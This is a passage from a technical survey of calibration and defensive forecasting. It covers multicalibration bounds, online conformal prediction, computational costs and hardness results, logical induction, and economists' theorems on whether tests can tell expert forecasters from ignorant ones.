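Fishelson and Mohri's bound also holds for $d$ simultaneous yes-or-no events, such as rain in $d$ cities, if the error for each forecast vector is defined as the error for the worst city. For any fixed accuracy the bound is polynomial in $d$, which no earlier method had achieved for such events, but it is still far too large to be practical for text. Peng proved that any method needs at least $d^{\,\Omega(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$ rounds, and Fishelson and colleagues proved that the number of rounds must grow exponentially in a power of $1/\varepsilon$ when $d$ is large enough.

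Calibration within groups, or multicalibration, is even harder. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) reports that the worst-case multicalibration error for $n$ categories is of order $T^{n/(n+1)}$, up to logarithmic factors. For $n=2$ this is the familiar $T^{2/3}$. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) achieves the corresponding rate for general vectors by solving expected variational inequalities.

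Huang and colleagues also give a method that needs far fewer rounds on simple data. If the true probabilities stay within a set of dimension $s$, its average error is of order $(n/T)^{1/(s+2)}$, again up to logarithmic factors, and the set does not have to be specified in advance. With ten categories and no such structure, $s$ is 9, and an average error of 0.1 takes about a trillion rounds. If the probabilities for each day's weather are instead a mixture of two fixed distributions, in proportions that vary from day to day, $s$ is 1, and about 10,000 rounds are enough.

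### Quantiles and a rule that ignores the data

People often want a range instead of a full distribution. One can be computed from the mean and variance using Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees that at least 90% of the probability lies within 3.2 standard deviations of the mean. This range is wide, since about 1.6 standard deviations would be enough for a bell curve. Forecaster can also aim for a quantile directly by announcing a number $p_t$ so that the outcome is at or below it in a fraction $q$ of the rounds. Two quantiles form a prediction interval, and the share of outcomes that fall inside it is its coverage.

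Perdomo and Recht show that if overall coverage is the only test, Forecaster can pass it by announcing only extreme values. Forecaster keeps a running total, adding $1-q$ for each round in which the outcome was at or below the forecast and subtracting $q$ for each of the others. If the total is zero or negative, Forecaster announces the highest possible value, which is certain to cover the outcome. If the total is positive, Forecaster announces a value just below the lowest possible outcome, which is certain to miss.

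For rainfall with $q=0.9$, Forecaster announces the maximum on nine days out of every ten and the minimum on the other, regardless of how much rain is measured. After 1,000 days, coverage is within 0.1 percentage points of 90% in any climate. Perdomo and Recht comment that the rule has nothing to do with uncertainty quantification.

Tests that depend on the forecast and the context expose it. On the days with the maximum forecast, coverage is 100% instead of 90%, so a test that gives weight only to those days finds an error of 0.1 every time. The conditional requirement is that

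$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x_t,p_t)\,\bigl(\mathbf 1\{y_t\le p_t\}-q\bigr)$$

stay small for every test $f$ in a class, where $\mathbf 1\{y_t\le p_t\}$ is 1 if the forecast covers the outcome and 0 if not.

Forecaster computes a kernel-weighted sum of the past coverage errors at each possible forecast. Forecaster announces the minimum forecast if the sum there is zero or positive, and the maximum if the sum there is zero or negative. Otherwise, Forecaster uses bisection to find two very close forecasts, with a negative sum at the lower one and a positive sum at the upper one, and chooses between them at random with probabilities that make the expected sum zero. Skeptic can gain only if the outcome lands in the tiny gap between the two.

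Reality could place the outcome there every time, so Perdomo and Recht assume that in each round Reality draws the outcome from a distribution that gives any interval of width $w$ a probability of at most $Lw$, for some constant $L$. The distribution may change from round to round and depend on everything that has happened so far, and Forecaster does not need to know $L$. This is still a restriction on the data, which the method otherwise avoids. Daily rainfall violates it, because the amount is exactly zero on many days. Adding a little random noise to the recorded amounts would restore the condition, but the guarantee would then apply to the noisy amounts.

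For the test $f=v\cdot\Phi$, the expected weighted sum is at most $\|v\|\sqrt{L+MT}$ if the features have squared length at most $M$. With ten non-overlapping groups of 1,000 rounds each and $L=100$, the bound for each group is about 100, so each group's expected coverage is within about 10 percentage points of the target.

### Online conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the output of any model into a set of plausible outcomes. Each possible outcome gets a score for how badly it fits the model's prediction, such as its distance from the prediction, and the set contains every outcome whose score is below a threshold. Online conformal prediction, where data arrive one round at a time, is an instance of the quantile problem because the threshold is a forecast of a quantile of the next score.

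Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced a simple method in 2021. For 90% coverage, it raises the threshold by $0.9\eta$ after each miss and lowers it by $0.1\eta$ after each hit. Over $T$ rounds with $M$ misses, the threshold moves by $\eta(M - 0.1T)$. It can't drift far outside the range of the scores, so the share of misses approaches 10% on every sequence. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) identifies the updates as gradient descent on the pinball loss, where the penalty here is 0.9 per unit when the threshold is too low and 0.1 per unit when it is too high.

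Unlike the data-blind rule, this method responds to the data, but both satisfy the coverage guarantee. Researchers know about this problem. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes as a baseline a "Trivial Predictor" that cycles between infinite and empty sets and has perfect coverage at the end of every cycle.

One remedy is to require low regret as well. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) considers scores that always equal half of the largest possible radius $r$. A constant threshold of $r/2$ has no pinball loss. The data-blind rule has a pinball loss of $0.05r$ in nine rounds out of ten and $0.45r$ in the other, so its average loss stays at $0.09r$.

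The other remedy is to require conditional coverage. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives a method that guarantees the target coverage among the rounds that share a threshold and within each of many overlapping groups, even for adversarial data. The data-blind rule fails to give the target coverage among rounds that share a threshold.

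When the outcomes are categories, a user can build the sets from probability forecasts, for example by taking the most likely labels until their probabilities add up to 90%. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) gives forecasts for which the sets contain the true label about as often as the forecast probabilities imply. This holds for every set-building rule in a collection fixed in advance.

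The strongest guarantee, coverage at every individual context, is useless without assumptions about the data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) considers methods that learn from a random sample and guarantee 90% coverage at each context for every possible distribution. If no single context has positive probability, as when the context is an exact air pressure, these methods must, with probability at least 90%, give an infinitely long interval for a numerical outcome. This holds even when the data are simple and a narrow interval would be enough.

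## What the computation costs

The bounds so far are stated in numbers of rounds, but Forecaster also has to finish each calculation before the next outcome arrives. The time this takes depends mainly on how the designer represents the tests and on whether the outcome is a single yes-or-no event.

### The work in one round

For yes-or-no outcomes, K29 finds its forecast by bisection, and each step computes the stake $S$ at one possible forecast. With $d$ explicit features, Forecaster keeps the running total $V$, so computing $S(p)=V\cdot\Phi(x,p)$ takes about $d$ multiplications, however long the record is. A general kernel may represent infinitely many features, in which case there is no finite $V$ to store. Forecaster must then go through the whole record, evaluating the kernel $t-1$ times in round $t$ for every forecast it tries. Over $T$ rounds, this takes about $T^2/2$ kernel evaluations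 multiplied by the number of bisection steps per round.

| Representation | One value of $S$ in round $t$ | A million rounds, one bisection step | A million rounds, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 features | 1,000 operations | $10^9$ | $2\times10^{10}$ |
| General kernel | $t-1$ kernel evaluations | $5\times10^{11}$ | $10^{13}$ |

Suppose a computer performs a billion operations per second and a kernel evaluation counts as one operation. For a million rounds, the feature method takes 20 seconds and the kernel method takes nearly three hours. For ten million rounds, they take 200 seconds and more than 11 days. The kernel method is faster only for records shorter than 2,000 rounds.

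Some kernels allow shortcuts. If the kernel is the product of a context part and a forecast part, Forecaster can compute the context part once per round instead of at every bisection step. The Fermi–Sobolev kernel without contexts takes even less computation. The term $\min(p,p_i)^2$ equals $p_i^2$ for past forecasts below $p$ and $p^2$ for those above, and the other term splits in the same way. Forecaster can therefore store partial sums in a sorted tree, so that even after a million rounds, finding each value of $S$ takes only about 20 steps.

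### How exact the root must be

Bisection stops near a root, not exactly at it, which leaves Skeptic a possible gain of some $\delta$ per round. In the proof of the $M\sqrt T$ bound, the squared length of $V$ then grows by up to $2\delta$ more in each round, so

$$|V_T|^2\le(M^2+2\delta)\,T .$$

With $M=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound on $|V_T|$ rises by only 5%.

Even this modest accuracy takes more halvings as the record grows, because a longer $V$ makes the stake steeper. If the feature vector moves by at most $L$ times the change in the forecast, a forecast within $\Delta$ of the root leaves a gain of at most $L\,|V|\,\Delta$. For a million rounds with $M=L=1$, 14 halvings keep the gain below 0.05. The Gaussian kernel of width 0.01 has $L\approx71$, so it needs 20 halvings.

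If Forecaster always uses the same number of halvings, the bound becomes $L\Delta T+M\sqrt T$, and the average error is no longer guaranteed to approach zero. In the first experiments with K29, which used ten halvings, $L\Delta$ is about 0.035. Forecaster can avoid this worst case by adding one halving whenever the number of rounds quadruples.

### What "near-linear time" assumes

When outcomes are vectors, Forecaster solves an expected variational inequality instead of finding a root. *Defensive Generation* gives the time for round $t$ as $\log t$ times a polynomial in the number of dimensions $d$, so the total time is nearly proportional to the number of rounds. Its solver is a variant of the ellipsoid method whose running time grows only as a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error in the solution.

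The claim depends on how quickly Forecaster can evaluate $S$. Farina and Perdomo state the running time of the extended K29 in terms of the time for one kernel evaluation, but the stake in their algorithm is a sum over all past rounds. With a finite list of features, Forecaster can keep a running total, and the claim is correct. With a general kernel, the total time is at least quadratic in $T$, as in the table.

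The solver also needs a quick way to check whether a vector is a possible forecast. After rescaling, the set of possible forecasts must contain a ball of radius 1 and fit inside a ball whose radius is polynomial in $d$. These conditions are mild. The bigger practical concern is that the polynomial bounding the running time is unspecified. If it were only $d^3$, forecasting over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would take more than $10^{14}$ operations per token.

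The choice of solver can affect the running time more than anything else. The algorithm in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* solves the inequality to within $1/t$ in round $t$ by repeated play, which takes about $t^2$ steps. Over a million rounds, this adds up to about $3\times10^{17}$ steps. Farina and Perdomo use the ellipsoid solver instead, which reduces the total over $T$ rounds to order $T\log T$ for a fixed list of tests. Allowing an error of $1/\sqrt t$ in round $t$ would also reduce the total for repeated play, to about $T^2$ steps. These errors add up to at most $2\sqrt T$, the same order as the usual guarantee, but the algorithm would lose its sharper bounds for tests that rarely apply.

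### Multicalibration from any no-regret learner

In April 2026, Farina and Perdomo used the same solver to turn any algorithm with low regret over a class of tests into a multicalibrated forecaster. Their definition of multicalibration requires the expected sum of $h(x_t,p_t)\cdot(y_t-p_t)$ to grow more slowly than $T$ for every test $h$ in the class, and it doesn't use bins.

The low-regret algorithm, or learner, takes the part of Skeptic. Each round goes as follows.

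1. Reality shows the context $x_t$, and the learner picks a test $h_t$.
2. Forecaster solves the expected variational inequality for the stake $S(p)=h_t(x_t,p)$ to within $\varepsilon_t$ and draws a forecast from the solution.
3. Reality reveals $y_t$, and the learner earns $g_t(h_t)$, where $g_t(h)=\mathbb E\,[h(x_t,p)\cdot(y_t-p)]$ is the expected gain from betting on test $h$.

**Theorem.** For every test $h$ in the class, $\sum_t g_t(h)\le\mathrm{Regret}_T(h)+\sum_t\varepsilon_t$.

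**Proof.** Add and subtract the learner's own earnings:

$$\sum_t g_t(h)=\sum_t\bigl(g_t(h)-g_t(h_t)\bigr)+\sum_t g_t(h_t).$$

The first sum on the right is the learner's regret against $h$. Each term of the second sum is at most $\varepsilon_t$, because Forecaster solved the inequality for this stake. This completes the proof.

The learner earns nearly as much as the best fixed test would have, but Forecaster lets it earn almost nothing, so no fixed test could have earned much. If the class also contains each test's opposite, the bound holds for absolute values too.

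K29 corresponds to a learner called follow-the-regularized-leader, which picks the test that maximizes past earnings minus a penalty for the test's squared norm. That test points in the direction of $V$, so its stake is a positive multiple of the K29 stake.

For a finite list of tests, the learner can instead be Hedge, which takes a weighted average of the tests and multiplies each test's weight by $e^{\eta g_t(h)}$ after every round, where $\eta$ is a step size. With 1,000 tests between $-1$ and 1, together with their opposites, Hedge guarantees that the sum of forecast errors weighted by any one test is at most about 3,900 after a million rounds of yes-or-no outcomes. K29 with the same tests as features has $M=\sqrt{1000}$ and a bound of about 31,600, but that bound also holds for all combinations of the tests with norm 1.

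Conversely, anyone with a multicalibrated forecaster can use it to solve expected variational inequalities. They fix a test $h$, show the forecaster the same context $x$ in every round, and respond to each announced distribution with the outcome that maximizes Skeptic's expected gain from $h$. Multicalibration keeps the average of these gains small. No fixed outcome would have given Skeptic more in any round, so an equal mixture of the announced distributions solves the inequality. So no technique for efficient multicalibrated forecasting can avoid the difficulty of solving these inequalities.

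### Late and missing outcomes

The solver needs the learner's current test but not the latest outcomes, so Forecaster can keep forecasting while it waits for earlier outcomes. Farina and Perdomo give the example of a doctor who predicts whether patients have a disease and learns the answer only at a follow-up visit, after a delay that varies by patient. The doctor needs a learner that tolerates delays, such as a form of gradient descent that updates whenever an outcome arrives. If the delays add up to $D$, the error is of order $\sqrt{T+D}$. When every outcome is 30 rounds late, $\sqrt{T+D}$ is about 5.6 times $\sqrt T$.

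Missing outcomes are harder to handle. A lender sees whether a customer repays only if it grants the loan, and it grants loans only when the forecast is high enough. Waiting does not reveal the missing outcomes, so with a small probability $\gamma$, Forecaster has to ignore its own solution and announce a forecast that leads to a loan. The learner uses only the outcomes from these rounds and divides the earnings by $\gamma$, which makes the result correct on average.

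The exploratory rounds add an error of order $\gamma T$, while dividing by $\gamma$ raises the regret to order $\sqrt T/\gamma$. Setting $\gamma=T^{-1/4}$ balances the two, making both of order $T^{3/4}$. For a million applications, ignoring constants, the lender would approve about 32,000 regardless of the forecast. The average error would be about 0.03, compared with 0.001 if the lender saw every outcome. The guarantee also requires Reality to fix each outcome before seeing the distribution of forecasts.

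### Many outcomes without randomization

All these methods randomize when outcomes are vectors. *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (Hazan and Kakade, 2012) gives strong evidence that a forecaster that does not randomize cannot be efficient when there are many possible outcomes.

Their result concerns a specific notion of calibration. Take all probability vectors over $d$ outcomes and cut this set into small simplices (triangles if $d=3$) of diameter less than $\varepsilon$. Each corner $v$ gets a test $w_v$ with weight 1 at that corner, falling linearly to 0 at the neighboring ones. The weak calibration error adds up the errors at all corners:

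$$\frac1T\sum_v\Bigl\|\sum_{t=1}^T w_v(p_t)\,(y_t-p_t)\Bigr\|_1 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose that for some constant $c>0$ and every $\varepsilon$, a deterministic forecaster could bring this error down to $\varepsilon^c$ in a total computing time, over all rounds, that is polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. Then a randomized program could find approximate Nash equilibria of two-player games in polynomial time.

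Computer scientists widely believe that no such program exists. Computing an equilibrium is one of the hardest problems in the class PPAD. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) describes the class as problems whose solutions must exist because of a particular combinatorial principle, so the difficulty is in finding them.

In Hazan and Kakade's proof, the forecaster predicts which pair of actions two players will choose. Both players see the forecast, and each draws an action from a smoothed best response to the forecast of the other's action. If the forecasts are calibrated, a typical forecast $p$ nearly matches how often the players choose each pair of actions when the forecast is close to $p$. Those frequencies come from the players' responses to $p$, so each player is responding almost optimally to the other, and their responses form an approximate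 Nash equilibrium.

The randomized methods of 2026 are consistent with this theorem. Its proof requires that the players see the drawn forecast before acting, and the methods' guarantees fail in that case. The methods also bound a different error, the weighted sum for one test of limited norm at a time. A test that collects the errors at all corners has a norm that grows with the square root of the number of corners, and that number is exponential in $d$. With the corner tests as features, the $\sqrt T$ bound for such a test is therefore useless until there are more rounds than corners.

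Hazan and Kakade left open whether a randomized forecaster could achieve exact calibration in time polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. Peng has since shown that it cannot, because the number of rounds alone must be at least $d^{\,\Omega(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$, which grows faster than any such polynomial.

### Tests that are quick to run and hard to pass

The methods above require knowing what Skeptic will stake at every possible forecast. But a test can also be a program that reads the finished record and returns only pass or fail. Suppose a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes such a test with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, whatever those probabilities are. Sandroni proved in 2003 that a forecaster who knows nothing about them can then pass with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ on every sequence by randomizing the forecasts. The theorem gives no bound on the computing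 time this takes.

*The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) shows how much time this can take. In its simplest result, a test that may run polynomially longer than a given time limit can fail every forecaster that runs within that limit. The test simulates these forecasters in turn and builds a sequence of outcomes, choosing each outcome so that the forecaster whose turn it is gives it a probability of at most 50%. It fails a forecaster only if this exact sequence occurs and the forecaster gave the sequence a probability below $\varepsilon$. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities rarely fails, but every forecaster within the time limit fails on this sequence once it is long enough.

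A test can also be much faster than any forecaster that passes it without knowing the true probabilities. For example, wet and dry days can be read as binary digits that spell out a number $m$, followed by a list of its prime factors. The test fails a forecaster if the list is correct but the forecaster, once $m$ was known, gave it a probability below $\varepsilon$. Checking a factorization is quick. A forecaster that knows the true probabilities fails with probability less than $\varepsilon$, because it gives the correct list a probability below $\varepsilon$ only when the list has less than that chance of appearing.

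An ignorant forecaster has to pass even when the correct factors of $m$ are certain to come next, so it must give those factors a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. Anyone could then factor $m$ by drawing digits from its forecasts and repeating this about $1/\varepsilon$ times. Much of modern cryptography assumes that nobody can factor large numbers efficiently.

Fortnow and Vohra's strongest test runs in linear time and replaces the factors with an interactive proof, in which a powerful prover convinces a verifier of some statement by answering random questions. The test fails a forecaster who gave too little probability to the prover's convincing answers. A forecaster who passes without knowledge could therefore supply those answers and solve every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

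These results also apply to defensive forecasting. To turn the factoring test into bets, Skeptic would have to stake money on the digits of the factors before they appear, which means factoring $m$ first. A forecaster who knew those stakes could read the factors from them. K29 takes little computation because its designer chooses tests whose stakes are easy to compute.

Fortnow and Vohra conclude that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to testing practical forecasting algorithms. In their factoring argument, Reality only has to pick two large primes at random and reveal their product before the primes.

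*Can Theories Be Tested?* (2013), by Chung, Lui and Pass, uses methods from cryptography to prove a result more favorable to ignorant forecasters. If Reality is a polynomial-time algorithm that computes each probability from past outcomes, an ignorant polynomial-time forecaster can pass, with high probability, any polynomial-time test that an informed one would pass. The example with two primes must fall outside this theorem if factoring is hard, because Reality keeps the primes secret and nobody else can efficiently compute the probability of the next digit from the record.

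### Logical induction

The most ambitious option is to test forecasts against every bettor that runs in polynomial time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) does this for mathematical statements, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is a 7. Each day a reasoner announces a price for every statement, and a theorem prover slowly settles more of them. A bettor, or trader, exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

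*Logical Induction* (2016) constructs a logical inductor much as a defensive forecaster is constructed. The algorithm lists all polynomial-time traders, gives each a budget and a smaller share of the total capital than the one before, and admits one more trader to the market every day. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ on day $n$, whatever turns out to be true, so the total gain stays below 1. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because traders must respond continuously to the prices.

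Continuity also resolves a logical version of Dawid's counterexample. A statement of the form "the price of this statement on day $n$ will be below 50%" is true exactly when its own price is low, just as Reality in Dawid's example sends rain after every forecast below 0.5. The logical inductor's prices for these statements converge to 50%, so closely that no continuous trader can profit from guessing which side of 50% they are on.

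The algorithm finds its prices by trying lists of prices one after another. With ten statements and prices in steps of 1%, there are about $10^{20}$ lists to try, each against 1,024 combinations of true and false, and the steps must shrink as the days go by. *Logical Induction* acknowledges an "abysmal runtime" and presents the algorithm as a theoretical ideal, not a practical tool.

Logical induction also lacks the finite-time bounds of K29. Its guarantee still holds however the prices on a finite number of days are changed, so it implies nothing about the prices on a particular day. No program can even compute how long to wait until the price of a provable statement comes within a given distance of 1. Such a program would make it possible to decide which statements are provable, which no program can do for a theory strong enough to describe computations. One could search through all proofs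 while checking whether the price comes within smaller and smaller distances of 1 in the computed times. The search would eventually find a proof of any provable statement, and the price of an unprovable statement would eventually fail a check because it stays away from 1 in the long run.

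## What a passed test says about the forecaster's knowledge

Suppose the chance of rain is 10% on half of all days and 90% on the other half, in an order that past weather does not reveal. An expert knows each day's chance and announces it. Another forecaster knows nothing and announces 50% every day. Both are calibrated in the long run, the second because it rains on half of all days. Their expected Brier scores are $0.1\times0.9=0.09$ for the expert and $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ for the other forecaster. The difference of 0.16 is the expert's resolution.

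Someone who wants to hire an expert could compare the two scores, but a single score is little evidence of skill. If every day were a fair coin toss, nobody could expect to score below 0.25. In a desert where it rains on 1% of days, a constant forecast of 1% requires no skill and scores about 0.01. Economists have asked whether a better test could recognize an expert from forecasts and outcomes alone, whatever the weather is like. They found that no test in a very wide class can.

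### Why an ignorant forecaster can pass

The first example was Foster and Vohra's randomizing forecaster, who knows nothing and stays calibrated on every sequence. Ehud Lehrer showed in 2001 that such a forecaster can also be calibrated on many subsequences at once, such as the days that follow a wet day. Sandroni extended the work from calibration to arbitrary tests in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (2003).

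In this setting, Forecaster gives the tester a complete theory before the first day. A theory states the probability of rain after every possible run of weather, so it amounts to a probability distribution $P$ over whole sequences. Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, states Sandroni's theorem with these premises:

- The test rarely rejects the truth. Whatever $P$ is, if the outcomes follow $P$, then the theory $P$ passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.
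- The test reaches a verdict after a finite number of days, which may depend on the theory.
- Forecaster knows the test.

For any $\delta>0$, Forecaster can therefore pick a theory at random so that it passes the test with probability at least $1-\varepsilon-\delta$ on every sequence. Economists call such a test manipulable.

The proof treats the whole sequence as one game between Forecaster and Reality. Let $V(P,\zeta)$ be the probability that Forecaster passes if Reality draws the outcomes from $P$ and Forecaster draws a theory from the distribution $\zeta$. If Reality had to reveal $P$ first, Forecaster could simply announce $P$ and pass with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The minimax theorem lets the players swap the order of their moves:

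$$\sup_{\zeta}\min_{P}V(P,\zeta)=\min_{P}\sup_{\zeta}V(P,\zeta)\ge 1-\varepsilon .$$

So some $\zeta$ does almost as well against every $P$, including a $P$ that puts all its probability on a single sequence. Vovk and Shafer applied the same step to one round at a time. Here the players have infinitely many strategies, so Sandroni needed Ky Fan's version of the theorem, which requires some continuity. The second premise provides that continuity, because the verdict on each theory depends on finitely many outcomes.

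In *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) replace the second premise. Their tests may need infinitely many outcomes to accept a theory, but any rejection must depend only on the outcomes so far and the forecasts actually made. Such tests satisfy Dawid's prequential principle, and they are the only ones a tester can apply to a weather service that announces one forecast each evening. They include calibration tests on any countable list of subsequences, and a test that compares Forecaster with a rival who raises every forecast of up to 50% by a fixed amount and lowers all the others by the same amount. An ignorant forecaster can almost always assign the actual outcomes a far higher probability than this rival does.

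Harsher penalties do not screen out ignorant forecasters. Suppose a test rejects true theories with probability at most 1%, and a contract pays the forecaster slightly more than 10 but takes away 1,000 if the test rejects the theory. An informed forecaster signs because the expected penalty is at most 10, which is less than the fee. But an ignorant forecaster can also keep the expected penalty below the fee on every sequence, and so has the same reason to sign. If the tester raised the penalty, the fee would have to rise too, or informed forecasters would no longer sign.

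### Secret tests and complete theories

The third premise matters because, as Olszewski and Sandroni show, no single random choice of theories gives an ignorant forecaster a positive guaranteed chance of passing every test of their kind, even if the tests need only pass the true theory half of the time. A tester could therefore benefit from keeping the test secret. The tester would also have to hide the probabilities of picking each test, since an ignorant forecaster who knows only those can still pass. Secrecy also rules out agreeing on the tests beforehand, which Vovk recommends.

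Alternatively, the tester can use the probabilities that a complete theory gives to future days. Pomatto explains a test of this kind. Let $R_n$ be the set of sequences that start with at least $n$ wet days but contain a dry day later. No sequence belongs to $R_n$ for every $n$, so under any theory the probability of $R_n$ tends to zero. The tester finds the smallest $n$ for which the theory gives $R_n$ a probability below $\varepsilon$, and rejects the theory if the weather falls in that $R_n$. If $\varepsilon=1\%$ and the theory is that rain is a fair coin toss, then $n=7$, so the tester rejects the theory if the first seven days are wet and a later day is dry.

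A true theory fails the test with probability below $\varepsilon$. An ignorant forecaster who draws from a finite list of theories is certain to fail if it rains for as many days as the largest $n$ on the list and then stops. But if the first day is dry, every forecaster passes. The test shows that no strategy is safe on every sequence, but forecasters would hardly ever fail it in ordinary weather. With more elaborate tests, every run of weather has some continuation that makes the ignorant forecaster fail, though that continuation may be very unlikely.

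Pomatto also points out an assumption behind the step where the probability of $R_n$ tends to zero. If a theory gives eternal rain any positive probability, the usual axioms of probability require that probability to rise close to one after enough wet days. Pomatto describes this as a form of faith in induction.

### Comparing forecasters with each other

Comparing a forecaster with a second one can reveal information that the first one lacks. In the opening example, one forecaster always says 50%, but it rains on 90% of the days when the expert says 90%. Sorting the days by both forecasts at once, a procedure called cross-calibration, shows that 50% is too low on those days.

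The expert can also take Skeptic's role and bet against the constant forecast. If the expert bets all their capital according to their own probabilities, it is multiplied by $0.9/0.5=1.8$ when the likelier outcome happens and by $0.1/0.5=0.2$ when it does not. Over ten days in which the likelier outcome happens nine times, the expert's capital grows about 40-fold. If the expert's probabilities are true, Ville's inequality makes it unlikely that anyone betting against them will grow rich.

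According to *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto 2021), Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare two forecasters by likelihood, assuming that at least one of them is informed. If both are ignorant, one may still win. If an ignorant forecaster hears the expert's forecast first, copying it is enough to tie.

### Restricting the possible processes

When there is only one forecaster, the tester can use a fixed benchmark instead. Suppose the benchmark treats rain as a fair coin toss, and a theory passes if it gives the weather of the next ten days a higher probability than the benchmark does. The benchmark gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences a probability of 1/1,024. An ignorant forecaster picks one sequence at random, rules it out, and gives each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. This theory beats the benchmark unless the chosen sequence occurs, so the forecaster passes with probability 1,023/1,024.

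The tester could require a theory to give the observed sequence at least 100 times the probability that the benchmark gives it. A theory's probabilities add up to 1, so the sequences on which it passes have a total probability of at most 1% under the benchmark. If rain is a fair coin toss, an ignorant forecaster will almost certainly fail, but so will an expert who knows this. The stricter test is fair to experts only if the tester can rule out that the benchmark, or anything close to it, is true.

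Pomatto determines when such an exclusion works. Forecaster may announce only theories from a given class, and the tester assumes that the truth is in that class. The class is testable if, for every $\varepsilon>0$, some test that decides in finite time has two properties. The test passes the truth with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, and for every strategy of an ignorant forecaster, the class contains a process under which that strategy passes with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

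A Bayesian who is unsure which process in a class is true can average over them with a prior. By the theorem, the class is testable exactly when, for every $\varepsilon>0$, some prior produces an average $Q$ at a distance of at least $1-\varepsilon$ from every process in the class. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. After enough days, the test passes a theory if the theory gives the observed weather a higher probability than $Q$ does. If the weather followed $Q$, any theory in the class would probably fail, however Forecaster chose it. Since $Q$ is an average of processes in the class, each strategy for choosing a theory must also fail under at least one of them.

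Suppose the chance of rain is the same every day, but unknown. The Bayesian with a uniform prior then forecasts by Laplace's rule, which gives each number of wet days in 100, from 0 to 100, a probability of 1/101. A forecaster who announces a constant chance passes if that chance gives the actual number of wet days a probability above 1/101. An expert who knows the chance is 70% passes if there are between 61 and 79 wet days, which happens with a probability of about 96%. If there are 70 wet days, a forecaster who picked a chance at random passes only if it lies between about 60% and 79%, which has a probability of 19%. With 7,000 wet days in 10,000, the random forecaster's probability of passing falls to about 3%.

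The table lists Pomatto's results for several classes.

| Class of processes | Testable? |
|---|---|
| All processes | No |
| Tomorrow's chance depends only on today's weather (Markov) | Yes |
| Distant days are nearly independent (mixing), and the class contains arbitrarily many processes that disagree completely about the distant future | Yes |
| A reference model and processes within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of it | No |
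| All processes at a distance of more than $1-\varepsilon$ from one fixed process | Yes, for that $\varepsilon$; no testable class contains this one |

Economists often use the fourth row to express doubt about a model. The averages of the processes in that row stay too close to the reference model for any test to reliably tell them apart from it.

A tester who restricts the class will reject an expert whose correct theory lies outside it. Olszewski and Sandroni also point out that if the class is simple, the tester can eventually learn the process from the data without an expert. If the tester knows that the chance of rain is constant, for example, they can estimate it directly by the time there is enough data for a reliable test. The test may still discourage ignorant applicants at the start, if they judge their prospects by the worst case.

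Limiting Forecaster's computing time also prevents some manipulation, as with Fortnow and Vohra's factoring test in the previous section. But a forecaster may fail that test only because it is bad at factoring. A similar test for weather would need a hard computational problem whose solution can later be read from the weather data.

Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, surveys these results as a theory of "strategic hypothesis testing".

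### Repetition instead of a true model

The economists' theorems assume that a true process exists and that an expert could know it. Shafer (2008), in *Using game-theoretic probability for probability judgment*, draws a different lesson from the fact that Forecaster can pass without such knowledge. In Shafer's view, people need to agree on a repetitive structure for the questions and the data used to answer them, but they don't need a valid objective model to exist. Once today's case has a place in a sequence of similar cases, defensive forecasting can give probabilities that pass the tests.

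Since Siméon-Denis Poisson distinguished two kinds of probability in 1837, people have argued over whether probabilities are objective features of the world or subjective degrees of belief. On a day with a 90% chance of rain in the opening example, an objectivist would call 90% the true probability and 50% a mistake, while a subjectivist would accept both as opinions. Shafer calls a probability a price that no betting strategy can beat. A bettor who knows only the past weather cannot beat a constant price of 50%, but one with the expert's information soon can. Someone with better satellite data might beat the expert's prices too. Probabilities in this sense can be tested, as objectivists want, but they are good or bad relative to a state of knowledge.

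This reply does not solve the employer's problem. Forecasts of 50% may be sound for someone who knows only the past weather, but the expert's forecasts are still more useful. The reply does explain why the ignorant forecaster's success need not be a kind of fraud, as long as nobody takes it as evidence that the forecaster knows more than the past weather.

Shafer (2008) notes in *What is risk?* that Forecaster can provably pass any given continuous test. The claim that some test is broad enough for passing it to imply good calibration and resolution is only a thesis, because those terms have no exact general meaning.

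### Single events

Rain at a wedding next Saturday is a single event, but the forecast for it is one of a long series of daily forecasts. Other questions belong to no obvious series, or to several that give different answers. Shafer holds that if no single sequence of earlier cases is the obvious one to use, people have to go outside probability theory and weigh evidence.

One method, Dempster–Shafer theory, applies probabilities to the reliability of the evidence and leaves some belief uncommitted. Shafer gives the example of two witnesses who disagree about whether someone paid for coffee. Each is independently reliable with probability 70%, and an unreliable witness may say anything. Because they disagree, they cannot both be reliable, which rules out a case with probability 0.49. The remaining cases are that only the first witness is reliable (0.21), only the second is (0.21), or neither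 is (0.09). Dividing by their total, 0.51, gives a belief of 41% that the person paid and 41% that they did not, while the other 18% supports neither answer.

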